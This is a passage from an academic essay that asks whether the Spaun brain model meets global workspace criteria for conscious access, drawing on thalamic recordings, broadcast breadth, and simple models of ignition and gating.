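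The network reproduces a well-known limit on doing two things at once. When people respond to two stimuli in quick succession, the second response is delayed, and the delay shrinks by a millisecond for each extra millisecond between the stimuli. In the network, early sensory areas process both stimuli in parallel. Later sensory areas then hold the second stimulus in a local memory until the first task releases the router.

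If another image follows the second stimulus and masks it, the memory fades faster, and the network sometimes fails to respond. This resembles the attentional blink, in which people miss the second of two targets that appear close together in time. The results below are for stimuli 50 milliseconds apart, with the second masked.

| First stimulus | Time to first response | Correct responses to second stimulus |
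|---|---|---|
| Normal | 396 ms | 49% |
| 10% stronger | 318 ms | 76% |
| Masked | 869 ms | 26% |

The longer the first task occupies the router, the more likely the second stimulus is to fade before its turn. With normal stimuli 500 milliseconds apart, correct responses rose to 90%.

These results support the workspace reading of Spaun, because competition between tasks is enough to produce a failure that workspace theorists treat as a failure of conscious access. Two things weaken this support. First, Zylberberg and colleagues adopt the convention of calling a stimulus "seen" when the network responds to it correctly. Second, each stimulus in their network helps to activate its own task-setting neurons, so a competition between tasks is also a competition between stimuli. In the example of the two memories, the digits have no such influence on the rules.

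The modellers also added the mutual inhibition themselves. They acknowledge that it is strictly necessary only when tasks conflict, and the two simulated tasks don't. They suggest that the brain might use it everywhere because it is a safe general policy. They also suggest that the brain may represent each routing pattern across a large population of shared neurons, in which case two patterns at once would combine into a wrong one. This second explanation wouldn't apply to Spaun, which gives each rule its own group of cells in the basal ganglia.

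A year later, Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues (2011), in *The human Turing machine*, directly connected rules to the workspace. They proposed that neurons whose activity ramps up over time represent competing productions, their term for condition–action rules. Sensory and memory neurons feed the competition in parallel. When one production reaches a threshold, it ignites, and the ignition can spread to distant regions. It may trigger a movement, change working memory, shift attention, or activate and broadcast previously latent information. The changed memory state then starts the next round. As in Spaun, the bottleneck is the competition between productions.

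Zylberberg and colleagues base the connection on a similarity between ACT-R and the global neuronal workspace. In both, many influences act in parallel and one production wins. This similarity in how selection happens does not settle whether a rule or a piece of information is selected. Zylberberg and colleagues distinguish the two in their list of effects, where a production ignites and may then broadcast a content. Spaun has the production and the repeated cycle, but this does not show that it has the ignition and the broadcast. Without them, the proposal gives no reason to call rule selection conscious access.

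The proposal was also conceptual. Its authors cited the router network as a first step towards implementing it, and *A neuronal device for the control of multi-step computations* (Zylberberg, Paz and colleagues, 2013) later described a network to address how neurons might assign a value to a variable. Spaun's general rules depend on the same separation between a fixed operation and the changing content it applies to.

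The timing doesn't match well either. Under the 2011 proposal, steps should take 100 to 250 milliseconds, but the simple and routing actions that Stewart and colleagues timed took 34 to 73 milliseconds. If Spaun has a conscious step, it probably consists of several rules in a row. The router paper similarly treats a delay of about 300 milliseconds as a sequence of ACT-R rules that take about 50 milliseconds each.

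### Whether the brain's gates carry content

Evidence that the thalamus matters for conscious perception may favour the workspace reading, because Spaun's thalamus puts the selected rule into effect. That depends largely on whether the thalamus carries the content that becomes conscious or only enables access to it. If it carries the content, its activity should differ between, say, a face and a house that a person sees. If it only enables access, its activity could be the same for both, as long as it differs between stimuli the person sees and those they miss.

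Fang, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Human high-order thalamic nuclei gate conscious perception through the thalamofrontal loop*, recorded simultaneously from the thalamus and the prefrontal cortex in patients with implanted electrodes. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings made inside the human skull, appears to describe the same experiment. Participants looked at striped patterns so faint that they saw them on only some trials. A delay stopped them from preparing their report in advance, because differences in brain activity between seen and unseen trials could otherwise reflect that preparation.

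Activity in the two regions synchronised at the onset of conscious perception, most clearly for the intralaminar thalamus, according to Neuroscience News' *Key Brain Gateway to Conscious Perception Identified*. Fang and colleagues concluded that the intralaminar and medial nuclei act as a gate that drives prefrontal activity. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call these nuclei the true "gatekeepers" of conscious perception in their letter, *Neural mechanism of conscious perception for potential clinical applications*, and say the study overturned the view of the thalamus as a mere relay. Four of the letter's seven authors also worked on the study, so the letter isn't an independent endorsement.

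The evidence is more limited than that. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists identify key gatekeeper of human consciousness* notes that the recordings may have missed some regions because doctors placed the electrodes where patients needed them. It also reports the researchers' suggestion that the thalamus may start the process while the cortex elaborates the content, which would make the thalamus's role mainly an enabling one.

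Other recordings complicate the idea that the thalamus comes first. *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks* reports on seven patients with long-term implants in the thalamus. When they saw a faint face, the intralaminar thalamus produced a brief electrical response called the thalamic awareness potential. The review places this response between an early signal of awareness in scalp recordings and a later one, the P3b. If the early scalp signal comes from the cortex, the cortex distinguished seen from unseen faces before this thalamic response. The two studies used different stimuli and recording methods, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the order of events is not settled.

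The thalamic difference also appears for touch. *Subcortical correlates of consciousness with human single neuron recordings* describes recordings made during brain surgery, while awake patients reported whether they had felt a touch on the palm. Neurons in the thalamus and other subcortical structures responded differently to detected and missed touches. Because the patients answered aloud after a delay, the difference is unlikely to reflect a hand movement. As with the faint faces, the comparison doesn't test whether the neurons represented what the stimulus was.

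Activity before a stimulus gives clearer evidence of enabling. *Rhythmic interactions between the mediodorsal thalamus and prefrontal cortex* combined recordings from the thalamus of six patients with whole-brain magnetic recordings from those patients and twelve healthy people. The phase of slow, ongoing rhythms in the mediodorsal thalamus and the prefrontal cortex predicted participants' performance on an upcoming visual detection task. The thalamic rhythm also accounted for the prefrontal rhythm's contribution to performance. A rhythm that precedes a stimulus can make the brain more or less ready to receive it, but can't carry its content.

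All of these recordings are correlational. *Role of thalamus in human conscious perception* (2025) instead used focused ultrasound to alter activity in different thalamic regions of healthy people during a perceptual task. This kind of causal test can show that the thalamus influences what people perceive, but a gate and a carrier of content would both do that.

Evidence about anaesthesia concerns a different question. Anaesthetics commonly act on the thalamus, and stimulating it can restore wakefulness in an anaesthetised subject. This suggests that the thalamus helps determine whether someone is conscious at all, which is a precondition for perceiving any particular thing.

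There is less evidence about the striatum, where rule selection would begin. *Interactions between phasic alerting and consciousness in the fronto-striatal network* links the striatum and frontal cortex to how a brief rise in alertness affects conscious perception. Alertness prepares a person for whatever comes next, so this also looks like enabling.

The anatomy gives Spaun's design some support. The mediodorsal nucleus, which appears in several of these studies, is one of the main targets of the basal ganglia's output, so a loop like Spaun's could influence the thalamic activity that accompanies conscious perception. But none of the recordings shows that the basal ganglia controlled that activity when a stimulus became conscious, and the recordings are also compatible with the cortex being the main influence on the thalamus.

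## How widely a selected content is sent

Even if opening the path from memory 1 counts as selecting the digit there, Butlin, Long and colleagues' third indicator also requires a global broadcast of that digit. In Popular Science's *Meet Spaun, The Most Complex Simulated Brain Ever*, Eliasmith says that the basal ganglia take information from one part of the cortex and route it to a different part, which is narrower than a global broadcast.

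That description alone doesn't rule out a broadcast, because several transfers in quick succession could spread a content through the whole system. Following particular digits helps show how far they get.

### Where one digit goes

Apart from action selection and routing, Spaun has eight components: the visual, motor and working-memory hierarchies, and the five subsystems. The table shows which of them a digit reaches in three tasks. The pattern task has two columns, one for a digit that appears only in a worked example and one for a digit that appears in both the question and the answer. In one published case, Spaun sees 3312 → 12, 3392 → 92 and 3362 → 62, and must then complete 3342, where the right answer is 42. The 9 is the first kind of digit and the 4 is the second.

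Entries marked "inferred" follow from what the component does or from the rules. The others rest on statements by the modellers.

| Component | Copying a 4 | Repeating a list that contains a 4 | Pattern task: the 9 in an example | Pattern task: the 4 in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual hierarchy | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Information encoding | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Working memory | yes | yes | yes | yes (inferred) |
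| Transformation calculation | no (inferred) | no (inferred) | yes | unclear |
| Reward evaluation | no (inferred) | no (inferred) | no (inferred) | no (inferred) |
| Information decoding | unclear | yes | no (inferred) | yes (inferred) |
| Motor processing | yes (inferred) | yes | no (inferred) | yes (inferred) |
| Motor hierarchy | yes | yes | no (inferred) | yes |

Some of these entries are less certain than they look. In their supplement, Eliasmith and colleagues say that copying doesn't use information encoding, because the task depends on the digit's visual features, not its concept. But the rules that Stewart and colleagues published for a slightly earlier version of Spaun seem to send the digit through it. The working-memory entry under copying also comes from those rules. This makes sense because the image has gone by the time the question mark appears. For reward evaluation, "no"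 means that the digit has no effect there. This subsystem checks whether the current input signals a reward in the current context, so it may well receive every image and do nothing with most of them.

No digit reaches all eight components. The 4 in the list reaches six, but most of these are stages on the way into memory and out again to the arm rather than separate destinations, so the count overstates how close this is to a broadcast.

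The representation of the digit also changes as Spaun routes it. In the copying task, Spaun preserves the digit's visual features, so it can draw a 2 with or without a loop to match the original. Stewart and colleagues did this by giving Spaun five ways of drawing each digit and a function that extrapolates from them to new handwriting. In the list task, Spaun stores only the digit's concept. The shape and the concept are both contents of Spaun, and each reaches some parts of the model that the other doesn't.

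The pattern task shows how little a component may keep of what it receives. Spaun puts the two halves of an example into separate memories. For 3392 → 92, these hold

V1 = THREE ⊗ P1 + THREE ⊗ P2 + NINE ⊗ P3 + TWO ⊗ P4

V2 = NINE ⊗ P1 + TWO ⊗ P2

The transformation subsystem then estimates the vector T that turns the first into the second:

T = V2 ⊘ V1

Here ⊘ is circular correlation, which approximately undoes convolution. Comparing NINE ⊗ P1 with NINE ⊗ P3 cancels the NINE and leaves a shift of two places to the left. Comparing the two terms that contain TWO leaves the same shift, and the remaining pairings mostly add noise. The subsystem averages T over the examples. When Spaun applies the result to 3342, the 4 and the 2 move into the first two positions, while the 3s move to positions before the start of the list, so Spaun won't recall them. The 9 therefore reaches the transformation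 subsystem and helps it work out the pattern, but the subsystem keeps a relation between positions and almost no information about the 9.

None of the published descriptions includes a path that carries a digit from memory back to the visual hierarchy. Butlin and colleagues' indicator explicitly requires information to flow back to the input modules, so Spaun appears not to meet that requirement, regardless of where else the digit is sent.

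### What "global" could mean

Theorists who agree that a workspace makes information globally available don't all mean the same thing by "globally available", and whether Spaun meets this condition depends on which meaning they use.

Under the strictest meaning, every module receives the selected content immediately. VanRullen and Kanai's conditions for an artificial workspace, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote them, require the system to copy the selected content into the shared space and immediately broadcast it to all the other modules. Spaun fails this test because every column of the table contains at least one "no".

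A content could also be global because every module can read it now, whether or not they all do. The ten modules that share a register in the earlier example work this way, and so can an explicit workspace whose modules take up a broadcast selectively. In Spaun, though, there is little difference between a module being able to read a content and being sent it, because when a connection is open, the receiving neurons respond to whatever arrives.

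At a shut gate, a signal might be available to a subsystem that doesn't receive it, since the signal may already be at the entrance. But the subsystem can't open the gate or request that it be opened. Only the winning rule can open it, and it does so based on its own condition, so it would be odd to call the signal available to the subsystem.

Spaun fits much better if "global" means that the system could send the content to any module when a rule called for it. The clearest evidence is the question-answering task, in which Spaun stores the list 4 3 8 6 before it receives the question. If the question is where the 4 is, it answers 1, and if the question is which digit is fourth, it answers 6. Spaun can answer either question from the same stored list. However, both answers go to the same place, since Spaun can only draw them. The question changes the operation on the list, but not the range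 of subsystems that receive the list.

How far Spaun meets this weaker standard depends on what "could" covers. If it covers rules that the modellers might add, then nearly any programmable system with enough wiring has a global workspace, and the standard is useless. If it covers only the existing rules, the result is mixed. Across the eight tasks, every component handles a digit at some point. Even reward evaluation does, because a 1 that appears after a guess means the guess earned a reward. But that 1 comes from the image, and no published description shows Spaun sending a digit from working memory to reward evaluation. So although each component receives some digit, it doesn't follow that any one digit could reach them all.

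The published tasks also don't test whether Spaun can use a digit stored during one task in another. In all of Eliasmith and colleagues' example inputs, the task cue comes before the digits. A person who has just repeated a list can then add its first two numbers without seeing them again. Spaun might be able to do something similar if its memory kept the list when the task changed, but none of the examples shows this.

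The later models that follow instructions would come closer to the weaker standard, because an instruction could specify a use the modellers hadn't planned.

### Whether a possible delivery counts

The usual definitions of access seem to support the weaker standard. Block defined access consciousness by what a content is available for, and Butlin and colleagues' third indicator also uses the word "availability". Something can be available without being used, as a fire extinguisher is to everyone in a building. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that a state is access-conscious to the extent that it is available. On that definition, a digit in Spaun's memory has a small degree of access consciousness, whether or not Spaun has a workspace.

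One of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's thought experiments might seem to further support the case that Spaun has a global workspace. In it, a conscious system's workspace connects to different modules at different times. Someone then installs permanent connections to all the modules, but leaves some of them inactive at any given moment. They think it absurd that the system would lose consciousness when the last connection was installed. Spaun also has permanent connections, many of which are inactive at any moment, so a defender could argue that its shut gates don't prevent it from having a global workspace.

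The system in the example was already conscious, and its workspace was already sending contents to a group of modules. The example therefore shows at most that adding inactive connections doesn't destroy a broadcast, which is not enough to conclude that inactive connections can make up a broadcast where there wasn't one.

Letting possible deliveries count raises a more serious problem. Most people can recall what street they grew up on and then use that information in speech, reasoning or planning. Before they recall it, the information is retrievable but not conscious. Mashour and colleagues, in a passage that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, make a related distinction within working memory, between items that attention has activated and silent states that "merely store previously computed states". If content were globally available whenever it could be routed, this distinction would disappear.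 Stewart and colleagues say that Spaun's working memory includes eight separate memory systems. Everything in them that some rule could move would count as globally available at the same time, whether or not it had won a competition.

A defender of the workspace reading needs a middle position, such as that a content is global when modules can use it without another round of selection. That would explain why a conscious thought differs from a memory that a person could recall. But a digit in Spaun's working memory doesn't meet this condition for most subsystems, because Spaun has to select a rule before it can send the digit anywhere new.

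This may be too strict, since some workspace theorists also include a selection step on the way out. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Juliani and colleagues think attention affects both what enters the workspace and what the modules receive from it. If a workspace can send contents to only some modules, Spaun's gates look more compatible with one. Spaun would still lack the earlier step, in which contents compete to enter a common pool from which the system distributes them.

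### The striatum as an audience

A defender of Spaun can reasonably object that the table leaves out the basal ganglia. Through the striatum, every rule can respond to the state of the cortex at the same time, much as each specialist in Baars's theatre audience responds if what appears on the stage concerns it. If the rules count as the audience, perhaps Spaun does broadcast the state of the cortex.

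The task digit is the best evidence that Spaun sends a selected content widely. When Spaun sees A followed by 3, a winning rule lets the 3 into the task area. From then on, the 3 affects how well every rule that tests that area matches. When a question mark appears, the rule for repeating a list matches well, while the rules for copying and recognition match badly because copying needs a 0 there and recognition needs a 1.

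Whether a content that reaches Spaun's action-selection mechanism has reached one consumer or many depends on how consumers are counted. Eliasmith and colleagues draw action selection as a single box, and if that box is one consumer, the content has reached only one, however many rules the mechanism contains. But each rule has its own condition and its own cells, and the rules do their matching in parallel. Baars's audience includes some very small specialists, such as individual motor habits, and someone who counts those as separate could count Spaun's rules as separate too.

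The objection is stronger if it concerns what the rules receive. A rule reduces a vector to one number, its degree of match. A 4 and a 7 both score close to zero on a rule that tests for an opening bracket, so the rule can't distinguish between them. It also can't store the digit, count on from it or draw it. It can only cause another part of Spaun to receive the digit, and that part then uses it.

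For a digit in a stored list, the rules receive even less. Convolution produces a vector that resembles neither of its ingredients, so

FOUR · (FOUR ⊗ P1 + THREE ⊗ P2 + …) ≈ 0

A rule that tested the list memory for FOUR would therefore miss a 4 at the start of the list. To find it, Spaun has to unbind the first position, which the information decoding subsystem does.

The order of events also matters. The striatum measures the state of the cortex before the basal ganglia select a rule, so a digit that stays where it is can affect the striatum as much as one that is about to move. In workspace theory, a content is sent widely because it has already been selected. The striatum's activity looks more like the evaluation of candidates.

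This last objection applies only partly to the task digit, because rules that test the task area can respond to the digit only after a winning rule has moved it there. In this one narrow case, Spaun does seem to broadcast, from the task area to the rules. But someone who is conscious of an instruction can follow it, repeat it aloud or complain about it. In the rules that Stewart and colleagues describe, the digit in the task area only helps to determine which rule wins, and none of them lets Spaun draw that digit or add it to another number.

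So the reply shows that information about the current task is widely available for control, but not that the digits Spaun works on are widely available to the parts that could work on them.

### What 900 neurons paid for

Adding a task to Spaun takes few neurons, which might look like further evidence of a broadcast. The Raven-like task needed 900 neurons, about 0.04% of the model, whereas a new working memory network would need 200,000, or 8%. At the draft chapter's estimate of 100 neurons per rule, 900 neurons are enough for about nine rules. If nine rules can put the whole cortex to a new use, the cortex may seem to have been sharing its contents already.

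The Raven-like task needs only 900 extra neurons partly because it reuses a cortical area added for an earlier task. To complete patterns like 3392 → 92, Stewart and colleagues added an area that works out the transformation between two memories, along with rules to route information to it. They pointed out that a Raven-like task could use the same area. In the final model it does, and the 900 neurons identify the task and change the flow of information. Eliasmith and colleagues likewise claim that a new task requires changes only to the basal ganglia as long as it uses the same cortical elements.

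This is good evidence of reuse. Spaun doesn't need a separate memory or motor system for each task, so the modellers are justified in saying that its components aren't task-specific. This reuse is also an advantage over a collection of single-purpose programs.

But the saving is weak evidence of broadcast, since a purely pairwise system could show it too. A telephone exchange can connect two existing subscribers for a new purpose with almost no extra resources, and nobody else on the network hears the call. The rules for the Raven-like task could work the same way, by opening existing connections in a new order.

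Measuring the resources needed to add a module would be more informative than measuring those needed to add a task. If eight modules all exchange information directly, they need 8 × 7 = 56 one-way connections. If each one sends to a shared workspace and receives from it, they need only 16. Adding a ninth module takes 16 more connections in the direct design and two more with the workspace. Butlin and colleagues, in a passage that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, give this efficiency as one reason for having a limited workspace, because pairwise communication becomes resource-intensive as a system grows. Spaun avoids much of that burden by leaving out connections that its tasks don't need.

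The 200,000 figure doesn't settle how widely a selected content is sent either, because it covers only the neurons in a new memory network. Eliasmith and colleagues don't say how many connections the rest of the model would need to use that network. Attaching a new subsystem and counting those connections would be a better test.

Spaun may have little use for a broadcast. In Baars and colleagues' analogy, a fire alarm goes to everyone because nobody knows in advance who will need to respond. But Spaun's modellers wrote the rules for its eight tasks, so they could specify the right recipient at each step. Sending every digit to every subsystem would have increased traffic without letting Spaun do anything new.

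### How many modules are enough

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that requiring a workspace to broadcast to every module is too strict. In their example, someone adds a module to a conscious system, and the new module can send information to the workspace but receives nothing back. They find it implausible that this would make the system unconscious, so they require only that the workspace broadcast to "sufficiently many" modules. They also doubt that a workspace would be less useful if some of its input modules received nothing back.

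On this version, Spaun can still qualify as a global workspace even though it has no path back to its visual hierarchy. But if losing one return connection can't change whether a system qualifies, it is hard to see why losing the next one would, and the same reasoning could continue until only one was left. The example is a good reason to reject "all", but it doesn't show what number should replace it.

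Requiring a broadcast to reach a certain fraction of the modules wouldn't help much. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an objection to their own view based on a network of five neurons. Two neurons respond to different inputs, one controls entry to the "workspace", one processes what gets in, and one moves a robotic limb. The processing neuron sends its output to the limb neuron and back to both sensory neurons. This broadcast reaches all of the modules, so the network passes the strictest test of breadth, which Spaun fails with 2.5 million neurons. Almost nobody believes that the five-neuron network is conscious.

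The variety of the receivers seems to matter more than the proportion. Dehaene and colleagues' 1998 model, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe it, connects the workspace to systems for perception, long-term memory, evaluation, attention and movement. In Spaun's list task, a stored digit reaches the system for movement. It doesn't go back to perception or on to evaluation, and Spaun has no long-term memory to keep it in. The digit therefore reaches one of the five kinds of receiver, or two if the basal ganglia count as an attentional system.

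The choice of standard affects more than Spaun. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that it is hard to say exactly how similar a system must be to the human workspace, citing Carruthers on animal minds, Birch on invertebrates, and Butlin and colleagues. A standard that includes every detail of the human workspace may exclude an animal only because its brain is laid out differently, but if the standard includes only the outline, the five-neuron network qualifies. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini prefer the outline and suggest that a further condition, such as the ability to think or to act as an agent, might exclude the smallest systems. They believe that language agents, which are AI systems built around a language model, could meet such a condition. It is much less clear that Spaun could, since it performs only eight tasks, all with digits.

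They also discuss the objection that researchers developed the theory to explain which contents are conscious within a person, not which systems are conscious at all. This objection suggests that, for Spaun, it is more useful to ask how much changes within a system when it selects a content than how many modules are enough for any system. According to the theory, the change in people is large, because information that only a few specialised processes could use becomes usable for speech, memory, planning and much else.

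In Spaun, selecting a content usually makes it only slightly more available. In the earlier example, memory 1 holds TWO and memory 2 holds SEVEN. Before the cue FIRST appears, neither digit is being sent to the arm. After the memory 1 rule wins, TWO is sent along one path to the arm, and Spaun draws it. Otherwise, both digits are as available as they were before.

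## Whether access is all-or-none

The neuronal version of workspace theory requires ignition, which concerns the strength of activity as well as its reach. Ignition has four parts. The workspace stays quiet when input strength is below a threshold. Activity is far higher just above that threshold than just below it. The activity spreads across distant areas at about the same time. It also codes the content, so a 4 and a 9 produce different patterns.

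A system can have some features of ignition without the others. A doorbell has a threshold and responds abruptly once it is crossed, but it makes the same sound whoever presses it. Spaun might likewise have abrupt changes that aren't ignition.

### Masked digits and missed words

The best-known evidence comes from experiments that hold a stimulus constant while changing whether people see it. In *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007) showed twelve people a digit for 16 milliseconds. A mask of four letters then appeared around the same spot, 16 to 100 milliseconds after the digit's onset. On each trial, participants said whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5, then rated its visibility on a 21-step scale from "not seen" to "maximal visibility".

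At the middle intervals, people's ratings clustered near the two ends of the scale. If seeing faded in gradually, they should have used the middle of the scale there. The share of trials they rated as seen rose steeply between 33 and 66 milliseconds and changed little on either side. The average threshold was 44 milliseconds.

Del Cul and colleagues used scalp electrodes to find which brain responses followed the same curve. The earliest waves were about equally large at nearly every interval, whether or not people saw the digit. A later wave, the N2, grew as the interval lengthened but lacked the curve's steep middle section. Only the P3, a positive wave that began to differ between conditions about 270 milliseconds after the digit, followed the curve. The P3 also differed between seen and unseen digits when the interval was always 50 milliseconds. The researchers traced it to a network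 across the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes of both hemispheres, together with renewed activity in visual areas.

This is good evidence of a threshold and of spread, and reasonable evidence of a jump. It provides little information about content, because the size of a scalp wave doesn't show which digit the brain is representing. Del Cul and colleagues also acknowledge that the statistics for the P3 were weak, although two separate analyses pointed to the P3. They add that a correlation can't show that the late activity causes seeing.

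Some effects in the experiment were not all-or-none. At intervals of 50 and 66 milliseconds, people compared the digit with 5 better than chance even when they reported not seeing it. At 50 milliseconds, unseen digits also evoked a small, brief version of the P3. An unseen stimulus can therefore influence an answer and reach some of the same brain areas as a seen one, so a change in Spaun's drawings after a faint image would not by itself show that the image had triggered ignition.

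Experiments on the attentional blink gave similar results. In a 2005 experiment by Sergent, Baillet and Dehaene, the easily missed second target was a word shown either 258 or 688 milliseconds after the first. According to Del Cul and colleagues, brain responses to seen and missed words began to diverge between 170 and 300 milliseconds. Activity then spread in an all-or-none way through a network like the one in the masking experiment. In lecture slides from March 2026, Dehaene (2026) still presents visibility ratings from the attentional blink as evidence that conscious perception is "all-or-nothing".

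Recordings from inside the skull help show how far activity spreads, which scalp recordings can only estimate. In *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009) recorded from ten patients while words flashed up with or without a mask. Masked words activated several cortical areas, mostly within 300 milliseconds, but without coherent activity between distant areas. The researchers interpreted this as a wave of activity that travels forward and quickly dies out.

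### How self-excitation produces a jump

Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux (2003), in *A neuronal network model linking subjective reports and objective physiological data*, proposed a mechanism for such findings and used it to simulate the attentional blink. Connections in their network run up from sensory areas and back down to them. According to Del Cul and colleagues, a stimulus that exceeds the network's threshold activates many distant areas together, even if it is brief, while a weaker one travels partway through the network and then vanishes because no loop of mutual excitation supports it.

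A single unit that excites itself is enough to show where the jump comes from. Its activity x changes according to

τ dx/dt = −x + w·H(x − θ) + I

where I is the input, τ sets how quickly the unit responds, w is the strength of its self-excitation and θ is its threshold. H is 0 when x is below the threshold and 1 when it is above. Without the middle term, x would simply settle at the value of the input.

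With w = 0.8 and θ = 0.5, a unit that starts at zero settles at 0.3 when its input is 0.3. An input of 0.55 takes x past 0.5, which switches on the self-excitation, and x climbs to 0.55 + 0.8 = 1.35. Increasing the input by 0.25 therefore raises the final activity by 1.05. If the input then stops, x falls to 0.8, which is still above the threshold, so the unit stays active.

The jump doesn't depend on this lasting activity. If w is only 0.4, an input of 0.55 still produces a jump to 0.95. But when the input stops, self-excitation alone supplies only 0.4, which is below the threshold, so the unit falls back to zero.

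The unit may also explain why a mask works only within a narrow range of intervals. With an input of 0.55, x takes about 2.4τ to reach the threshold. If a mask cuts the input off sooner, x decays and the unit doesn't ignite. With an input of 1, x takes only 0.7τ, so a stronger stimulus can reach the threshold despite an earlier mask. Near the threshold, a little noise can determine the outcome, which would explain why people see the same display on one trial and miss it on the next.

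A smooth S-shaped curve in place of H can also produce a jump, so the result does not depend on H being a sudden step. The curve must be steep enough that w multiplied by its steepest slope exceeds 1, because a small rise in activity then feeds back a larger one. For w = 0.8, the steepest slope must exceed 1.25. With a shallower curve, activity may rise quickly with the input, but it passes through every level on the way.

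An S-shaped curve in averaged data therefore can't establish a jump. Single trials are more informative, because a jump should leave them in two clusters with few in between. In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) examined human responses to sounds trial by trial. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of the states in which a system can settle. At first the trials formed one cluster, whose activity grew with the strength of the sound. After about 250 milliseconds they separated into a high-activity cluster and a low-activity cluster.

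A single unit can't spread activity across areas or code more than one content. A network could do both if each digit had its own group of mutually exciting units in several areas, and groups for different digits inhibited one another. A 4 would then ignite the 4 group in all its areas and suppress the 9 group. Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, simulated a network with many such states, only one of which ignites at a time. A state that had ignited spontaneously could block an external stimulus. They offer this as a model of inattentional blindness, in which someone absorbed in one thing fails to notice another in plain view.

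### What a gate does to a content

Spaun's gates only multiply, so a content of strength c arrives with strength g × c, where g is how far the gate is open. The table compares a gate with the self-exciting unit, using w = 0.8 and θ = 0.5 as before.

| | Content of strength 0.3 | Content of strength 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate shut (g = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Gate open (g = 1) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Gate after it closes again | 0 | 0 |
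| Self-exciting unit | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Self-exciting unit after the input stops | 0 | 0.8 |

The open gate preserves the difference between weak and strong contents, and transmission stops when the gate closes. The receiving area may keep what it received, but it would do so through its own connections.

The control signal, on the other hand, can be very abrupt. Suppose that one rule competes with a single rival whose utility stays at 0.5. The Nengo weights behind the earlier "store", "recall" and "new task" example give these steady values, without the noise of spiking neurons:

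| Utility of the rule | Opening of its gate | Content of 0.3 arrives as | Content of 0.6 arrives as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

A change of 0.02 in utility takes the gate from shut to more than half open. Most of this abruptness comes from mutual inhibition between thalamic cells, since the drives they receive differ only slightly when the two utilities are almost equal. Once the gate is open, the stronger content is always twice as strong as the weaker one. Spaun's selection therefore responds to the control signal in a sharply nonlinear way but does not amplify the content.

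The strength of a content in Spaun can vary smoothly, even though each neuron's spikes are all-or-none, because it depends on the combined activity of many neurons. Eliasmith and colleagues calculated the weights for reading a vector out of a group of neurons by minimising the difference between the vector and its estimate, so a group that received 0.6 and output 1.4 would have a large error.

The method used to build Spaun would nevertheless allow ignition. *BioSpaun* (2016), which describes a version of Spaun with more complex neurons, compares the method to a compiler. A modeller specifies a system of equations, and the method finds connections that make spiking neurons follow them. Those equations could include the one for the self-exciting unit. So if Spaun's routing doesn't ignite, that is because of the functions its modellers chose, not a limitation of spiking neurons.

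### A faint letter and a faint digit

The best case for all-or-none access in Spaun starts with a faint stimulus that acts as a cue. The published descriptions give no results for images of different contrast, so this case is a prediction from the design. It assumes that a fainter image produces a weaker visual vector, although the visual hierarchy might partly correct for this.

A letter A should prepare Spaun for a new task. If a faint A raises the utility of its rule only to 0.4 while another rule has a utility of 0.5, the other rule wins. The task area keeps its old contents, and Spaun carries on as if the A had never appeared. If a slightly darker A raises the utility to 0.6, its rule wins, Spaun prepares for the new task, and everything it draws afterwards may change. A plot of Spaun's behaviour against the contrast of the A might well look like the curve for masked digits.

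This would be more than a threshold on the final response, because it would also affect working memory and the motor system. The strength of the vector that the rule sends depends on the gate and not directly on the A, so a faint A can produce a strong signal.

The strong signal, however, is the fixed output of a rule, and any image that triggered the rule would produce the same output. The vector for the A is as weak as before and stays in the visual part of the model. The outcome also depends on what the A competes with. With the weights used above, there is a fixed minimum, because a utility below about 0.17 has no effect on the striatal cells that inhibit a rule's output. Above that minimum, the threshold moves with the utility of the strongest rival, so the same faint A could win at one moment and lose at another. This dependence on rivals alone is compatible with workspace theory, in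 which other contents can also keep a stimulus out.

Digits in a list fit all-or-none access less well. By the time a digit appears, an earlier symbol has already opened the storage gate, so even a faint digit passes through at whatever strength it has, without having to win a competition.

A modeller could change this with a rule such as "if memory 1 holds TWO, send TWO to memory 1". If a weak TWO won the competition, the rule would strengthen it, which would raise the rule's utility further. This would create a self-exciting loop through the basal ganglia, and one such rule per digit would make the loop specific to the content. None of the published tasks uses such rules. Even if they did, the jump would occur in only one memory, and spreading it would take further transfers.

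Spaun may have another threshold before the gates, where it turns the image of a digit into a concept. Eliasmith and colleagues describe this mapping without stating a threshold, but an associative memory could easily have one. Suppose that each concept has a group of neurons that stays silent until the image matches it with a strength of 0.3. If the group's output rises in proportion to the excess, a match of 0.35 gives an output of only 0.05, so the output doesn't jump at the threshold. If the group instead switches to full strength, any 2 that passes the threshold, faint or bold, produces the same clear TWO.

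The second design would have a threshold, a jump and activity that codes the content. If Spaun works this way, its concept stage resembles ignition more closely than its gates do. The effect would still be confined to one subsystem. No feedback would strengthen the image, and TWO would reach the rest of the model only through the usual gates. If the copying task bypasses the concept stage, a faint digit in that task might not be subject to the threshold.

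The masking experiment is a reason not to treat a local jump of this kind as conscious access. Del Cul and colleagues estimated that a region in the middle ventral temporal lobe, on the side of the brain opposite the digit, responded with the same initial strength at every interval above 16 milliseconds. This includes 33 milliseconds, when people missed most of the digits. If the estimate is right, part of the human visual system can respond at full strength to a symbol that the person doesn't see. Seen digits differed from unseen ones in later activity in other parts of the brain.

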